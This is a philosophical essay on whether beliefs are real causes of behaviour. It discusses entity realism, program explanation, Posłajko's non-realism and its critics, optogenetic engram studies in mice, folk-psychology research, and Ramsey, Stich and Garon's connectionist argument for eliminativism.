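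In that paper Nanay sets aside the question of whether the unobservable things that scientists postulate exist. Ian Hacking took it up in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), where he defended *entity realism*. Physicists regularly build devices that use electrons to interfere with other, less well-understood parts of nature. Hacking thought this practice should convince us that electrons exist, even if we don't accept any particular theory of what they are.

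Hacking's physicists rely on what he calls the "well-understood causal properties" of electrons. They know what electrons do in a range of conditions, not just in a single case, while leaving open which deeper theory of electrons is true. This is a good precedent for knowing a state's causal profile without having defined its kind. But it gives little support for doing without kinds altogether, because physicists couldn't build their devices if they couldn't expect one beam of electrons to behave like another.

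Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, applies Hacking's test to the mind. He proposes that if changing what a mental representation represents directly changes behaviour, we have a reason to accept that representations of that kind exist. He avoids relying on people's reports about their own minds because he thinks introspection is unreliable. He argues against the view that perception and action can be explained without representations. But he claims only that we should be realists about "at least some" mental representations, a category that ranges from states of the primary visual cortex to beliefs. An eliminativist about beliefs could consistently accept this, since the representations that pass the test might not include beliefs.

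Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, doubts that such manipulations are as independent of theory as Hacking's test requires. She discusses Nanay alongside the philosophers Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini, who hold that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations. On Thomson and Piccinini's own criteria, a neural signal is a representation only if it has content and a suitable functional role, such as guiding behaviour. An electrode can record a single neuron firing, but not all firing represents something, so researchers need the criteria to tell whether they have recorded a representation. Drayson concludes that the experiments give us reason to believe in representations only by supporting theories that include them.

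Her conclusion seems right about the word "representation", but it is less damaging to the claim that a particular group of neurons made an animal move. To support that claim, an experimenter needs a theory of how the electrode works and some comparisons, but not a theory of what makes a state a representation. The same goes for "belief". In the functionalist argument, most of the classification happens after the causal profile is known.

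### How a general property can explain

In the account so far, Anna's own state, or one of its tropes, is the only cause of her walk, and the general property of believing plays no part in explaining it. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whose functionalist defence of folk psychology was described in the previous section, have an account of how a general property can explain an effect that it does not produce. They call this *program explanation*.

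One of their examples is a closed glass flask of water that cracks when the water boils. A particular molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break a bond. But we can also explain the crack by the temperature of the water, even though the temperature does not itself strike the glass. At that temperature, some molecule was all but certain to strike hard enough, and it made no difference which one did.

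Pettit gives the general condition in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A higher-level property *programs* for an effect if the state that realises the property brings the effect about, and any other state that could have realised it would have done so too. Anna and Carla both believe that someone is knocking and want to know who is there. If either a P state or a Q state would have sent its owner to the door, then a friend who knows that Anna has this belief and desire can explain her walk without knowing which neural state Anna was in. So the property that Anna and Carla share can explain what they both did, even if Lewis is right that it causes nothing.

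A property *makes a difference* to an effect if it programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. Suppose Anna was already on her way out when she heard the knock. Her belief still programs for her arrival at the door, because any state that realised it would have taken her there. But it makes no difference, since she would have arrived anyway. List and Menzies argue that causes are difference-makers, and that whether a lower-level property excludes a higher-level one therefore varies from case to case. Pettit thinks the program model deals with Kim's problem more simply.

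The condition about "any other state" affects the choice between the two readings. In the crowd of a hundred people, Lewis's version of functionalism counted Ben as a believer. If a state like Ben's, which would never make him go to the door, can realise the belief, then having the belief does not ensure that a person who wants to know who is there will go and look. The explanation works without exceptions only if every state that realises the belief has the right disposition itself, as the token reading requires. On Lewis's version, the belief explains Anna's walk only if we assume she is a normal member of her population.

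### Posłajko's double

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), uses the idea of difference-making to argue that beliefs are not causes. He thinks that beliefs exist, and that many attributions of belief are true, but that beliefs are not *real*. By this he means that believing is not a natural property, one that grounds objective similarities and has a place in causal explanations. (His other main argument, that people who share a belief need have little in common, depends on evidence about believers.)

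Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, reconstructs the argument as starting from the claim that the truth of a belief attribution depends on more than the believer's present inner state. Many philosophers accept this because they think the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. Posłajko argues that philosophers who reject that view should accept the claim too, because even if content depends only on what goes on inside a person, it depends partly on the past events in which she acquired her concepts.

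Suppose that fake scientific evidence makes a man give up one belief and adopt another, and that he acts on the new belief. In a nearby possible world he has a double whose present inner states are just like his. But the double acquired his concepts differently, so his beliefs have different contents. The double sees the same fake evidence, goes through the same inner change and performs the same action. The evidence could not alter either man's past, so it changed their beliefs only by changing their present inner states. Posłajko concludes that those inner states caused the actions, and that the actions depend on the beliefs only because each belief has one of these states as a part.

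Horowitz replies that this conclusion differs only in wording from the view that beliefs are causes. If content does depend on the past in this way, everyone can agree that inner states cause actions, and that something outside those states helps to settle what they are about but contributes nothing to the action. We can call the inner states beliefs and classify them by something outside them, or, as Posłajko does, keep the word "belief" for the wider condition that includes the past. Horowitz thinks that no hidden fact could show that one of these usages was the correct one.

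Davidson's example of sunburn makes the reply easier to accept. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but a lamp could have caused a burn exactly like it that hurt just as much. If someone says that her sunburn kept her awake, a pedant could object that the burn kept her awake and that its connection with the sun was irrelevant. They would still agree about everything that happened to her skin.

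Horowitz considers one reason to prefer Posłajko's usage, which is that people ordinarily think of a belief as something that causes behaviour *because of* its content. He doubts that the ordinary concept is so specific. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, a reply to several critics, Posłajko says that anyone is free to call other states "beliefs", but that philosophers care whether any state is both a vehicle of propositional content and a cause of behaviour. This does not quite answer Horowitz, because the inner states he has in mind could count as both. To exclude them, Posłajko has to require that the content itself contributes to the effect. Some philosophers, notably Tyler Burge, would say that content does contribute, even when it depends on the thinker's surroundings.

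Even if Posłajko is right that content contributes nothing, the token conclusion does not follow. The evidence still produced a particular inner state in each man, and that state led to his action. If the state plays the rest of the belief role, a functionalist who accepts premise 1 will call it a belief. Posłajko's argument is better suited to the type reading, especially to content types. It suggests that grouping people by what they believe does not group them by what moves them to act.

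Horowitz defends beliefs as causes even though he holds, on other grounds, that no concrete thing has content. He thinks that the inner states behind our behaviour have a logical structure, and that this is enough to explain why we can predict behaviour so well by attributing beliefs. Frances Egan takes a milder position in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Mace and Roskies describe her in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* as a realist about the vehicles that carry representations and a pragmatist about their contents. On either view, a particular state in Anna could have sent her to the door, although it is not an independent fact about that state that it means "someone is knocking".

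### Memory traces in mice

Memory researchers have come closer to picking out particular states and testing what those states do. An *engram* is the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain and that later supports recall. Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT developed a way to tag the cells active during one experience and switch them on later. The researchers alter cells in a mouse's brain so that the cells make a light-sensitive protein when active, except while the mouse is eating food that contains the drug doxycycline. They withhold the drug during the experience they want to study and restore it afterwards. Light from an optical fibre will then make the tagged cells fire.

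Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Stimulation of a Hippocampal Engram Activates Fear Memory Recall*, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while mice received foot shocks in a box. They then moved the mice to a different box and stimulated the tagged cells with light, turning it on and off. The mice froze (kept still, as mice do when afraid) more while the light was on. Light did not increase freezing in mice whose cells had been tagged during an experience without shocks.

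A year later, in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez, Liu and colleagues changed the effect a memory trace had on behaviour. They let mice explore a harmless box, A, and tagged the dentate gyrus cells that were active there. The next day they shocked the mice in another box, B, while using light to reactivate the cells from A. Back in A, the mice froze more than control mice that had undergone the same procedure without the light-sensitive protein, although none of the mice had been shocked there. In a third box, C, they froze no more than the controls. The researchers also tried the procedure on cells in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, and found no false memory.

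In the 2012 experiment the researchers could compare the same mouse with the light on and with it off, which is good evidence about what that mouse's own tagged cells did. They could not do this for the main result in 2013, because no mouse can have its first shocks in box B both with and without its cells from A firing. The claim that a particular mouse froze in A because of what the researchers had done to its trace therefore depends on a comparison with other mice, and that comparison requires a type. The researchers used a provisional neural type, "cells in the dentate gyrus that were active in box A". The result in CA1 shows why they could not have used a broader one, such as "cells in the hippocampus that were active in box A".

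The experimenters did not need a definition of memory. Someone could deny that the mice had a false memory of a shock in A and say they had only come to associate A with something unpleasant, but the freezing and its cause would be the same. Drayson's point about theory still applies to a degree, since the experimenters assumed that their tag marks active cells and that freezing is a sign of fear. But those are theories about a tool and a behaviour, and they don't define memory.

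Later experiments showed more about what these traces do. In 2014, Redondo and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tagged dentate gyrus cells in male mice during shocks and later reactivated the cells while the mice spent time with females. Afterward, the mice tended to be attracted to light they had previously avoided. The tagged cells' effect on a mouse's behavior depended on what else the mouse had learned, much as the effect of Anna's belief depends on what else she believes and wants.

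Immediately after the shocks, Ryan and colleagues, also at MIT, gave mice a drug that blocks the making of new proteins (*Engram Cells Retain Memory under Retrograde Amnesia*, 2015). When returned to the box where they had been shocked, these mice froze much less than untreated mice, as if they had forgotten. But they froze when the researchers shone light on the tagged cells. The trace could still produce fear, but the sight and smell of the box no longer activated it properly. Whether these mice still had the memory depends on whether a memory has to respond to ordinary reminders or only has to produce the right behaviour once something activates it. Researchers who disagree about this can still agree about what the cells in each mouse would do.

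## What people commit themselves to when they attribute beliefs

When a friend says that Anna went to the door because she believed someone was knocking, he might mean that a separate state inside her, with that content, caused her to go. He would then be wrong if her brain contained no such state, so someone who takes the argument to be about tokens would have a claim to deny. But he might mean only that you would expect this of someone who took there to be a visitor. In that case, finding no separate state in her brain would not contradict him. Commonsense functionalists take the belief role from everyday psychology, so they need to know which he means.

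Posłajko thinks he means the first. As Kalis notes in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, Posłajko's claim is about "the common sense of the contemporary, educated, western person". He claims that such people at least implicitly attribute internal, causally active states to believers. Kalis disagrees, but finds two kinds of support for the claim in Posłajko's book: ordinary language, and psychologists' research on *mindreading*, the everyday ability to work out what other people think and want.

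The linguistic support comes from Frances Egan, who in 1995 compared "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" with "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded" and saw no reason to think that "because" works differently in the two sentences. But she also held that people can treat mental states as causes without taking any view of how the mind is built. The sentence about the fire leaves open whether one wire failed or the whole circuit did, and the sentence about smoking may be just as unspecific.

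Posłajko thinks people attribute beliefs to Anna from surface evidence, such as what she says and does, rather than by detecting her inner states directly. He thinks these attributions are often correct, but that people go wrong when they then infer that a deep internal state must be making her act.

### Two ways of being a cause

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, examines the psychological research and finds no support for the claim. He relies on a distinction between two sorts of cause. One event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. A cause *produces* its effect if it is part of the mechanism that brings the effect about. When a stone breaks a window, the impact produces the break. The window also broke because it was brittle, but its brittleness is a fact about what the glass would do if something struck it, not a second impact. The philosopher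 Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that explaining an action by a belief is like explaining the break by the glass's brittleness. Curry accepts that actions depend on beliefs, and asks whether anyone has shown that ordinary people think beliefs *produce* actions.

Most children pass *false-belief tasks* at about the age of four. To pass, a child has to recognise that someone else holds a belief that the child knows to be false. Children who can do this also tend to be better at working out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Understanding dependence takes exactly this kind of reasoning, so this link does not show that children think of beliefs as producing anything. Curry knows of no mindreading experiment designed to find out whether adults think of beliefs that way.

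Psychologists studying how people explain behaviour have come closer to the question. Henry Wellman's laboratory found that when something physical had moved a person's body, preschoolers gave almost only physical explanations, but nearly all their explanations of intended actions mentioned states such as beliefs and desires. Bertram Malle found that the more intentional people think behaviour is, the more likely they are to explain it by the agent's reasons. In experiments Tania Lombrozo reported in 2010, participants rated how far each of two agents had caused an outcome. The outcome depended on both agents, but only one had a direct physical connection with it. Participants rated the two about equally when both had acted intentionally. When people explained accidental behaviour mechanically, they also took the physical connection into account.

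Lombrozo's result is the most relevant, but it concerns the link between an agent and an outcome, not the link between a belief and an action. Someone who ignores the physical route from Anna to a broken vase may still think that a belief moved her arm. Malle and Wellman themselves assume that people treat reasons as causes, though Curry is right that they cite Davidson for this rather than data. Curry adds that it is simpler to suppose people treat beliefs only as reasons than as both reasons and causes. Simplicity is a weak guide here, because people may well hold views more elaborate than their explanations require. The experiments neither support nor refute Posłajko's claim.

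These psychologists cite an argument that Davidson made in 1963. Suppose Anna also believes that she left her keys in the lock, and wants to take them out. Both beliefs give her a reason to go to the door, but this evening she goes only because of the knock. Davidson asked what makes one of them the reason she acted on, and answered that it must be connected with the cause of her action. Curry replies that going to see who is there is a different action from going to fetch the keys, even if the two would look alike. But something has to make this walk one action rather than the other, and Davidson was asking what that is. A follower of Ryle can often answer that Anna would have stayed in her chair without the knock, but this doesn't work if she would have got up for the keys anyway.

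Even so, Davidson thought of beliefs as dispositions, and he took the cause of an action to be an event associated with the belief, such as Anna's noticing the knock. His argument therefore does not show that a stored belief itself causes the action.

### Other languages and other customs

Posłajko speaks only of educated Westerners. Kalis collects evidence that not everyone is familiar with the belief role, which is a problem for a functionalist who wants to say something about human beings in general. The linguist Wierzbicka found notions of knowing and wanting in every language she studied, but not notions of believing and intending. Another linguist, Gladkova, compared the English "believe that" with the Russian verb *sčitat'*. Both express an opinion that the speaker has grounds for. The English phrase also suggests some willingness to argue for the opinion and to give it up if there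 are good counterarguments. The Russian verb doesn't suggest this, and it applies to opinions that someone has taken a good deal of time to form. If Gladkova is right, Anna's thought about the knock, which took her about a second, is a belief but not a case of *sčitat'*. Applying Lewis's method to platitudes about *sčitat'* would therefore define a different role.

Communities also differ in how they explain behaviour. The anthropologist Carey studied communities in the Moroccan High Atlas whose members generally explain what someone does by mentioning other behaviour or the person's appearance ("he is unshaven") rather than beliefs or intentions. Rosen, another anthropologist, describes communities under political oppression that act as if they had no inner lives, to protect their culture from hostile powers.

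These cases show that people can get along while saying little about beliefs, but not that people lack the idea of belief. Carey himself says that nobody could understand even simple sentences without attributing some intention to the speaker, and people who hide their inner lives from outsiders presumably think they have inner lives to hide. The linguistic evidence is more of a problem for functionalists who regard the belief role as part of universal common sense, though less so for desire, since Wierzbicka found the concept of wanting everywhere.

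### Understanding people before describing them

In *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Komorowska-Mach begins with research on infants. Amanda Woodward found in a 1998 study that infants who watch someone reach repeatedly for an object keep track of which object the person is after. Gergely and Csibra argue that by about 12 months infants can judge whether an action is an efficient way to reach a goal in the circumstances, without having adult ideas of belief and desire. Baillargeon, Scott and He credit children in their second year with understanding false beliefs, but Komorowska-Mach argues that, by their own account, such a child attributes to someone a mistaken picture of a whole scene rather than a set of separate beliefs.

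Komorowska-Mach thinks that language makes the divisions. We grasp another person's outlook as a whole but have to describe it one clause at a time, so a belief and an emotion come to look like two things. Yet nobody asks exactly how many beliefs Anna has about the knock. Komorowska-Mach compares "belief" to "windy". We say that branches break because it is windy, without supposing that an object called windiness breaks them. Unlike Ryle, she thinks people do assume that something inside a person causes behaviour, but that they have no opinion about whether it comes in separate pieces. Anna's friend would therefore be right even if Anna had only the single map-like state that Lewis imagined.

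The infant studies are not strong evidence about the functionalist's first premise, which concerns what "belief" means, because adults might use the word for something that infants don't keep track of. The point about counting is better evidence because it concerns how adults talk. Komorowska-Mach offers her account only as a plausible alternative that shifts the burden of proof. She doubts that ordinary surveys could settle the matter, since their questions would probably impose philosophers' categories on respondents.

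### What Posłajko still claims

In his reply, Posłajko says that Komorowska-Mach describes mindreading much better than his book did. He concedes that mindreading does not require people to posit inner causes, and that people do not think of beliefs as solid objects. But he maintains that they think of beliefs as standing states, stored in the mind until something activates them, and that the way we talk encourages this view.

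Posłajko thinks the simplest assumption is that "because" works the same way in psychology as elsewhere. Brice Bantegnie had offered examples in which it is not causal, such as "7 is a prime number because it is divisible only by 1 and itself". Posłajko answers that we can know such things a priori, whereas the connection between people's reasons and their actions is partly contingent. Ryle's window is a better example for Posłajko's critics. A brittle window doesn't always break when a stone hits it, so that connection is contingent too.

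Kalis suspects that Westerners who regard beliefs as inner causes got the idea from philosophers and psychologists. Posłajko suggests that philosophers may instead have got it from Western culture and made it systematic, though he admits he is speculating. He still claims that Westerners treat beliefs as causes at *some* level of their talk about the mind, though perhaps not a very important one.

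Curry borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the *craft* of attributing beliefs and the *theories* people hold about what they are doing when they attribute them. He denies only that the craft involves inner causes. In a later paper, *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, he allows that Posłajko may well be right about the theories.

### If a belief is a pattern

Dispositionalists think that people are right about belief in their everyday craft of attributing it. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that someone believes something if they match, closely enough and in the right respects, a *dispositional stereotype*, which is the cluster of actions, thoughts and feelings that people associate with that belief. Anna tends to go to the door, to say "someone's there" if asked, and to be surprised by an empty landing. These tendencies are enough for her to believe that someone is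 knocking. Ben, who hears the knock but would never go to the door, may match the stereotype only partly, and Schwitzgebel allows that some people are in between believing and not believing.

An eliminativist therefore has no inner token to look for. To show that Anna has no belief, the eliminativist would have to show that she lacks the dispositions, and her friend can see that she has many of them.

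Bantegnie describes two more ambitious kinds of dispositionalism, without endorsing either. In the weaker one, lawlike generalisations hold the dispositions in a cluster together. In the stronger one, the cluster also has a common underlying basis. The stronger version again gives neuroscientists something to look for in Anna. If they found no such basis, a defender of that version would have to either admit that she has no belief or adopt a weaker view. The weaker version is open to an objection about kinds, because there may be no such generalisations. Posłajko thinks there is little evidence for them.

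Interpretivists also do not require an inner token, since they hold that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. Curry combines this view with dispositionalism. He holds that Anna believes that someone is knocking if her dispositions fit the model that some interpreter uses for a person who takes the world to be that way. He applies this only to the beliefs that people attribute in everyday life. He thinks it is a separate question whether cognitive scientists will find inner states that also deserve the name "belief".

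An eliminativist can still deny that believing is a useful *kind*. Posłajko borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which a person who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in because she likes cold water. Posłajko compares believers to heads of state. Many people really are heads of state, and diplomats need the category, but he knows of no interesting generalisations about its members.

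Curry answers that people who share a belief fit an interpreter's model in the same way. Jan and Lena both think that Poland will qualify for the World Cup, and knowing this helps their friend Alicja predict their bets and their disappointment if the team fails. But she could predict much less from the shared belief if she didn't also know that they care about football and like to gamble, as in the example of the cold sea. This dispute is about the type reading, since Curry and Posłajko agree that Jan and Lena have the belief.

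### Whether a pattern needs an interpreter

Posłajko argues that dispositionalists don't need interpretivism and are better off without its metaphysics. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, replies that a dispositionalist has to say which dispositions make up a belief. Anna, who believes that someone is knocking, is disposed to go to the door, to be surprised if the landing is empty, and to sneeze at pepper. Only the first two dispositions are relevant to her belief, and another person could share the belief without sharing all her dispositions. If the relevant dispositions are those that arise from a particular inner state, then the belief might as well *be* that state, and dispositionalism becomes psychofunctionalism. Schwitzgebel avoids this by using stereotypes to pick out the relevant dispositions, but the stereotypes come from folk psychology, so Curry concludes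 that Schwitzgebel is already an interpretivist.

Curry goes further and says there could be no beliefs if nobody had such models. He compares believing to being nutritious. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but it would not be nutritious, because being nutritious is partly a relation between food and eaters.

The first half of this argument is persuasive, because dispositionalists need some way to select the dispositions, and Curry says Posłajko has not offered one. The second half does not follow so easily. People decided how large a rock has to be to count as a boulder, but there were boulders before there were people. A stereotype might likewise determine which pattern we are talking about, even though Anna would have had the pattern if nobody had thought of the stereotype. Curry says there would be no reason to group these dispositions together without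 folk psychology. That may explain why nobody would have noticed the pattern, but it does not show that the pattern would not have existed.

Bruno Mölder, another interpretivist, tries to explain how beliefs differ from boulders. The introduction to Studia Semiotyczne's *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue on Posłajko's book, describes the dilemma Mölder faces. If interpreters' actual judgements settle what people believe, it is hard to see how an interpreter could attribute a belief falsely. If they don't, talk of interpretation seems to add nothing. Mölder answers that we can check whether something is a boulder by straightforward observation, but we have to fit information from several sources into a coherent whole to attribute a belief. Posłajko replies that this may show only that beliefs are harder to identify than boulders.

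If Curry is right and everyone gave up folk psychology, as some eliminativists have imagined, there would be no beliefs, even if nobody's dispositions had changed. If he is wrong, people would still have beliefs that nobody attributed to them.

### What this means for the first premise

Evidence about how people attribute beliefs is relevant to what the belief role includes. If ordinary people require a belief to be a discrete inner cause, the first premise sets a condition that is hard to meet, and neuroscientists might discover that nothing meets it. If they require only a pattern of dispositions, the condition is about as easy to meet as Jackson and Pettit supposed, and the second premise is almost certainly false on the token reading. Psychofunctionalists can ignore this evidence because they take the belief role from science.

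If Posłajko is right that educated Westerners regard beliefs as stored states that make people act, this is one platitude among many on Lewis's method, and a state that did everything else we expect of a belief could still count as a belief if that platitude were false. To get the token conclusion from Posłajko's claim, an eliminativist would also have to show that people would stop calling a state a belief if it turned out not to be discrete. None of these studies tested that. They also can't show whether Anna's brain contains a discrete state with the content that someone is knocking, because they are studies of the people who describe her.

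## The argument from neural network models

A brain might store what a person believes without storing each belief separately. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built two small computer networks that store information in this way, and argued that if human memory works like them, people have no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether it does, and they expected some readers to conclude instead that human memory must work differently, since people obviously have beliefs.

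The networks belong to *connectionism*, an approach in cognitive science that models thinking with many simple connected units, loosely based on neurons. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky 1988) describes models whose numerical values correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so a model need not have a unit for dogs or a unit for fur. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky, Stich had already predicted that very radical conclusions would follow if such models could cover a broad range of psychological phenomena.

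### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues begin by claiming that folk psychology is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, have content, and help to cause other attitudes and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that one belief can be causally active while another, equally relevant belief is inactive.

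In their example of losing a belief, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Strictly speaking, he can't have forgotten only that. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, tells a version in which Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, and she points out that he must also have stopped believing that he unplugged something. But people do talk as if someone could lose a single belief along with its immediate consequences, and Egan accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like modularity.

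Ramsey and colleagues illustrate an idle attitude with the example of Alice, who went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mails and believed she could do so there, and she also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either pair could have caused her to go. Ramsey and colleagues say that common sense allows for three possibilities: the first pair caused her to go, the second did, or both did. Perhaps only the wish to see her assistant was active that day, although the wish to send e-mails would have caused her to go if she had not wanted to see him. They give a similar example about inference. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. When he concludes that the butler is lying, he may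 be relying on either belief or both.

Older models of memory fit this picture easily. In a *semantic network*, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and can check whether a search of the memory activated the node for "cats have paws".

### What the two networks stored

Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111. In a typical network, each hidden unit multiplies each input by the *weight* of its connection, adds the results to a number of its own called a *bias*, and passes on a value that depends on the total. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' values. If every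 unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases.

Ramsey and colleagues set the weights and biases by *back propagation*, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the errors in the output. They read an output near 1 as "true" and an output near 0 as "false", and stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true propositions and below 0.1 for all six false ones.

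| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | not taught |
| Cats have | true | true | true | not taught | not taught | false | false |
| Fish have | not taught | not taught | false | false | true | true | true |

The network also gave the right output for two of the combinations it had not been taught, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

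Network B had the same training plus one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two trained networks differed in many places throughout, and the differences did not correspond systematically to the added proposition. In a semantic network, the difference would have been one extra node.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues do not say that they started B from A's finished weights. Training usually begins from random weights, and two networks trained from different random weights can end up very different even if they learn the same propositions. So some of the difference between A and B may not come from B's having learned that fish have eggs.

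### Two arguments from one pair of networks

The paper draws two conclusions from these networks, and they bear on different readings of the functionalist argument.

The first argument is about attitude tokens and concerns the parts of a single network. Whenever Network A processes an input, many of its weights, biases and hidden units contribute to the output, and each of them helps to store information about many propositions. No part of the network stores only "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition played a causal role on a particular occasion. If Clouseau's memory were like this, nothing in his head could be the belief about the hotel, whether active or idle.

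The second argument, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to Jerry Fodor, is about content types and compares different networks. Folk psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectible description. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues say these networks have no projectible feature in common that connectionist theory can describe, so to a connectionist they are a "chaotically disjunctive set" rather than a genuine kind.

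Neither argument depends on the other. Only the second would succeed if every network had a separate part for "Dogs have fur" but the part differed from network to network. If the networks were all alike and none had separable parts, only the first would succeed. The second argument starts from the premise that A and B both store the proposition, which implies that there are instances of the belief, so it can support kind dissolution at most. An eliminativist who wants to show that nobody has ever believed that dogs have fur has to rely on the first.

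Both arguments also rely on the inference, discussed earlier, that if a theory fails, what it described does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues suggest drawing this inference only when nothing in the new theory is similar enough to be identified with what the old one described, as when physicists replaced *caloric*, a fluid that was supposed to be heat, with the motion of molecules. They admit that deciding what is similar enough is a judgement call.

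### Looking for a hidden separate part

Critics suggested that the networks may store propositions separately, in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out something similar in their networks, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument. They think critics need to show that such storage is likely.

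The codes they chose make the added proposition a poor test. In all sixteen original codes the ninth digit is 0, so the ninth input unit is always off and its connections have no effect. The code for "Fish have eggs" turns it on. Someone could therefore change only the four weights leading from that unit in the finished Network A, so that "eggs" affected each hidden unit exactly as "gills" does. The output for "Fish have eggs" would then be above 0.9, as it is for "Fish have gills", and the sixteen original outputs would stay the same. Restoring the four weights would remove the new information and change nothing else.

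This shows that a network with distributed storage can take on something new through a small local change. The widespread differences between A and B therefore reflect how the networks were trained as well as what they store. The example does not show that the original sixteen propositions are stored in separate parts of the network. The change works only because the codes happened to leave a unit unused, and it stores more than one proposition, because it also determines the output for "Cats have eggs."

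Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (online 2008), say they have a concrete counterexample to the first argument. They take its central idea to be that when the units and connections that store one representation are active, every other representation stored in them must be active too. Egan describes their example as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument can answer that nothing in such a network is both really separate and really distributed. That answer works against the four weights from the ninth unit, which are a local patch on a distributed network.

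The answer does not work in general, however, because things can be separate under one description and thoroughly mixed under another. The groove of an old record stores a double bass and a piccolo in a single wavy line, and no stretch of the line belongs to the piccolo alone. An engineer can still filter out the high frequencies and leave the bass. Whether the weights of a trained network can be divided up in some comparable way can't be settled by looking at the weights one at a time, which is roughly what Ramsey and colleagues did. (Researchers now have methods of searching for such states in much larger networks, described in a later section.)

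### Patterns of activation

Another proposal is that the separate states are *patterns of activation*. When Network A receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Several people suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that this point, or the state it describes, is the network's belief that dogs have fur.

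Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, unlike activation patterns. Most of their readers had believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they had probably not thought about it that day. A network has at most one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "kangaroos are marsupials" only while it is processing that input.

The reply is good for stored beliefs, but not all beliefs are stored. Anna's state is short-lived, beginning with the knock and ending on the landing, so a passing pattern is a reasonable candidate for it. Egan similarly suggests that current patterns might explain the beliefs at work in a particular episode, while connection strengths might explain the standing ones. She adds that the rival view, on which the mind stores sentences in an inner code, also lacks a single account of both kinds, since nobody has room for a separate sentence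 for everything they believe.

Another problem with the proposal is that "Cats have gills" also produces a pattern in the hidden units, even though the network's output for it is "false". So having the pattern for a proposition is more like considering the proposition than believing it. To count as a belief, the pattern would also have to lead to a high output.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a third version, on which the long-standing belief is the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern. Such a disposition lasts, as a sugar lump is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues object that it is the wrong sort of lasting state, because the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions. Nobody can therefore say that the disposition about the hotel was active in Clouseau's inference while the one about the train was idle.

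This objection works only if beliefs must be separately active. Dispositionalists like Schwitzgebel do not require this, since they hold that having the relevant dispositions is enough for having a belief.

### Which belief did it?

The philosopher Andy Clark agrees that it must be possible to say whether a particular belief caused a particular action, but he denies that we have to find a separate part of the network to do it. As Stich reports the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, we only have to ask what would have happened without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have dialled if he hadn't believed that there had been a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. On this proposal, the first belief caused the call and the second did not, however the brain stores them.

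Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion and the belief about the hotel played no part. If he had lacked the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test therefore wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not the cause. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several reasons for one conclusion.

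Stich is right about the test as it stands. When there is a backup cause, we usually find the actual cause by tracing the process that produced the effect, but a network like A has no separate process to trace. Clark's test still gives sensible results when there is no backup, as with the crash and the cats. If human memory were like Network A, we would lose at most a definite answer about which of two sufficient beliefs produced the effect. The claim that there is always such an answer is at best one of Lewis's many platitudes, which need not all be true. It would be odd to conclude from the lack of an answer that Clouseau believed neither that the hotel was closed nor that the train had stopped running.

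### Egan's reply

Egan objects to the inference from "no separate part of the network stores this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition plays no causal role". The inference works only if a representation has to be a separate part of the network to have effects, and she finds no argument for that. Connectionists who write about distributed representations treat them as having effects.

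By itself, this does not address the worry as Forster and Saidel state it. Their worry is that Network A's representations all seem to act at once, so that none can be active while another is idle, not that they do nothing.

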